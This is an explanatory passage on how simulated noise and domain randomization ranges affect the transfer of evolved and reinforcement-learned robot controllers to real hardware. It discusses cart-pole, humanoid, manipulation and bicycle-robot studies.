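
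More trials did not always help. Carvalho and Nolfi compared 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 trials per evaluation, increasing total computing time in proportion to the number of trials. The hopper, the humanoid and a four-legged robot improved with more trials, one robot showed no significant difference, and a two-legged walker got worse. The researchers suggested that many trials can favour "mediocre but reliable" strategies, which avoid very low scores but never achieve high ones. If so, a robot can become overcautious even when selection ranks controllers accurately.

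Noise in the motor commands did much less harm than variation in the starting posture. A robot can correct a disturbed movement at the next step, but a bad starting posture may make it fall before it can recover. One scoring formula gave a bonus for staying upright, and many robots stood still to get it. With that formula, evolving with moderate motor noise of 0.3 gave better results than evolving with noise of 0.01, even when the finished controllers were tested at 0.01. The stronger noise made robots less likely to settle on standing still.

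Seth had similarly suggested that noise might help his homing robots evolve by removing poor solutions on which evolution would otherwise get stuck. In both cases, the best noise level for evolution could be higher than the real robot's. A designer who uses simulated noise for this purpose is no longer trying to imitate the robot's sensors or motors.

### Domain randomization

Robot researchers now usually train neural networks with reinforcement learning instead of a genetic algorithm. Reinforcement learning adjusts a controller's weights according to the rewards it receives. Researchers still add randomness to simulators. In domain randomization, the simulator draws properties such as friction, mass, motor strength and sensor delay at random from chosen ranges, often once per episode. An episode corresponds to a trial, so this is mostly between-trial noise in the terms used for the earlier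 experiments.

*Physical AI* (2026), an overview of the field, writes the aim of this training as

maximize over θ the average of J(π_θ; ξ), with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

where π_θ is a controller with weights θ, ξ is one set of simulator properties, J is the controller's expected score under those properties, and p describes the chosen ranges. Training therefore favours the controller with the best average over the whole range, which may not be the best controller for the real robot.

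Suppose a fast controller scores 1.0 when friction is within 10% of its estimated value and 0.2 otherwise, while a slow one scores 0.7 at any friction. The simulator draws friction evenly from the chosen range.

| Range of friction in training | Fast controller's average | Slow controller's average |
|---|---|---|
| ±10% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| ±15% | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| ±20% | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| ±40% | 0.40 | 0.70 |

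With a range of 20% or more, training favours the slow controller. If the real friction is within 10% of the estimate, the robot then scores 0.7 when it could have scored 1.0. Longer training would not correct this, because the slow controller has the higher average score across that range. If the problem were too little training, the controller would also do badly in its own simulator.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that "Broader is not always better", because excessive variation can make controllers too cautious on the actual robot, reduce precision, or make the task unnecessarily hard to learn. It recommends measuring the important properties as accurately as practical, then varying those that remain uncertain. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) also warns that overly broad ranges can lead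 to risk-averse behaviour and slow training, and cites earlier evidence that mild randomization can outperform heavy randomization.

### A narrow range on a real cart and pole

Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, tested several ranges on a laboratory cart that runs along a track with a pendulum hinged to it. The cart has to swing the hanging pendulum upright by moving back and forth. A separate controller then keeps it balanced.

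The balancing controller transferred directly after training with fixed physical properties. It recovered when the researchers tapped the pendulum up to about 14 degrees from vertical. The simulator was accurate for that task, but training still included randomness because the starting position varied and the network sampled its motor voltages from a learned distribution.

The first swing-up controller worked in an exact simulator but broke the real cart's plastic wheel in about two seconds. It switched the motor from nearly full power in one direction to nearly full power in the other within a twentieth of a second. When the researchers added moderate noise to the simulator, the same violent switching appeared in simulation. They then smoothed the motor commands and trained new controllers with different amounts of randomization. In some runs, the randomization ranges started at zero and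 widened gradually.

The following table shows how often each controller swung the pendulum up in 100 simulated tests with severe disturbances, and whether it worked in the laboratory.

| Properties varied in training | Range | Simulated successes | Worked on the real cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (two runs) | – | 83 and 82 | No |
| Three motor properties | ±5%, widened gradually | 100 | Yes |
| Three motor properties and hinge friction | ±10%, widened gradually | 88 | No |
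| Three motor properties and hinge friction | ±10% from the start | 0 | No |
| All physical properties | ±10%, widened gradually | 88 | No |
| All physical properties | ±10% from the start | 0 | No |

The last zero may be a misprint, because the paper also gives an average time of 2.88 seconds to reach the upright position in those tests.

On the real cart, training failed both without randomization and with the wider ranges, which resembles the Sussex result. But the evidence is limited, and Xu and Tran themselves describe it as coming from a limited campaign. The successful run used fewer properties, a narrower range and a shorter period of widening than the run with four properties, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the range. If one of the seven training runs had succeeded by luck, there would be a one in seven chance that it was the narrow one.

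The run with four properties at ±10% from the start failed in training. Its controller never swung the pendulum up, even in undisturbed simulations, yet its average score of −915 was better than the −1,329 of the controller that did. Under the reward formula given for the first swing-up controller, a controller loses 10 points for each step the pendulum hangs straight down, or about 7,000 over a full test of 700 steps. If the later runs used the same formula, a score of −915 means that the tests probably ended early, perhaps because the cart ran off the track. Training may have favored ending the episode quickly because that lost fewer points than learning to swing the pendulum up.

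Widening the range gradually avoided that failure in simulation but did not produce a controller that worked on the real cart. Xu and Tran suggest that the broad ranges may have included unrealistic versions of the machine. The motor constants are a possible example. In an ideal electric motor, the constant that relates current to torque equals the one that relates speed to voltage, and the paper lists the same value for both. If the simulator varied them independently by 10%, they could differ by more than 20%, and the controller would be trained partly on machines that cannot exist.

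### Widening the range of object positions

*AffordSim* (2026) compared ranges in a different task, where a robot arm had to pick up a banana and put it on a plate. The controllers learned from simulated demonstrations in which the banana's position was either fixed or varied within a window of 10 to 30 cm. In the real tests, the position always varied within a 10 cm window. Four learning methods had ten real trials each at every setting, and the table shows their combined successes. A fifth method never succeeded.

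| Window in training | Demonstrations | Successes in 40 real trials |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed position | 300 | 2 |
| 10 cm | 300 | 7 |
| 15 cm | 675 | 10 |
| 20 cm | 1,200 | 12 |
| 30 cm | 2,700 | 11 |

The best result here came from training on a wider range than the real one, but this is only weak evidence for erring towards too much noise. The number of demonstrations rose with the size of the window to keep their density the same, so the 20 cm window had four times as many as the 10 cm one. Chance alone would also produce a gap as large as the improvement from 7 to 12 successes about 30% of the time.

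Only the fixed position and the 10 cm window had the same number of demonstrations. The 10 cm window had seven successes and the fixed position had two, which suggests that variation helped, but a gap that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The 30 cm window had one success fewer than the 20 cm window, so these trials do not show that the wider window did harm. The gain had at least levelled off, even with more than twice as much training data.

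What was varied made a larger difference. When backgrounds, lighting and object positions all varied in training, the four methods succeeded in 12 of 40 tests. They succeeded in 11 when lighting was held fixed, but in only 2 when object positions were. The banana's position changed in every real test, so a controller trained with only one position had not practised the most important part of the task.

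### Different kinds of randomness

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of randomness on a humanoid robot 180 cm tall and weighing about 100 kg. One group of controllers trained with ordinary domain randomization, including changes of up to 40% in friction and in the mass of the robot's parts. Another trained with random forces at the joints. The third trained with extra joint forces that a small neural network with random weights computed from the robot's current state. The simulator redrew those weights for each episode, so within an episode the disturbance followed a fixed but unknown rule.

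On the laboratory floor, all three kinds of controller followed speed commands about equally well. The researchers then had the robot walk over a soft gym mat 6 cm thick, which none of the training had modelled. Every controller trained with ordinary domain randomization fell. Some trained with random forces completed the test, as did all trained with state-dependent forces.

This result fits Jakobi's advice to vary the simulator between trials in ways a controller cannot predict. The forces may also have covered more of the simulator's errors, because the effect of a soft floor or a flexible joint depends on how the robot is moving. The experiment did not equalize the overall strength of the three kinds of randomness, so their form may not explain the whole difference. Cha and colleagues had to limit even the most successful kind to half of the parallel simulations, because the robot otherwise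 failed to learn a proper gait.

How often the simulator redraws its random values can also matter. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) studied networks that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Redrawing the background or the camera's position in every frame, instead of once per episode, raised real-world success by roughly 3–8%. But in the ultrasound study, a new random input for every frame made transfer much worse. A likely reason is that a robot arm can ignore the background, whereas the ultrasound robot needs each image to follow from the last.

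Randomness can also help in one part of a simulator but not in another. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports that starting each training episode with a random motion helped the robot learn a stable way of riding almost at once. Randomly varying how strongly the motors responded had "no clear benefits" and did not improve success on the real robot. The paper presents this as a practical observation, not a controlled result.

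### Choosing ranges today

Wide variation appears to have failed for different reasons in these studies. Misranking best explains why the simulated humanoid could not learn to walk from varied starting postures, since more trials helped. The cart controller trained on the full range from the start never learned its task. The main risk described in both overviews of broad ranges is overcautious behaviour, but neither the cart nor the banana experiment measured caution directly. To identify overcaution, researchers would have to show that a controller had learned its whole training range well but still moved more slowly or less precisely on the robot than one trained on a narrower range.

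Some current methods adjust the range during training. *Physical AI* describes automatic domain randomization, which widens each range only when the controller performs well enough within the current one. This makes training less likely to fail at the start, but the final range can still be wider than the real robot requires. The overview also concludes that moderate variation around a well-chosen value often works better than a single estimate.

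*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines calibration with very broad variation for a robot arm. The researchers measured the real camera's position and varied it only slightly around that value in simulation. They varied the scene's appearance much more, with 920 lighting conditions and 957 surface textures. This closely resembles Jakobi's division between features a controller should use and features it should learn to ignore. The researchers found that randomization significantly improved transfer, but they had not tuned the ranges extensively and left open whether narrower or wider ones would work better.
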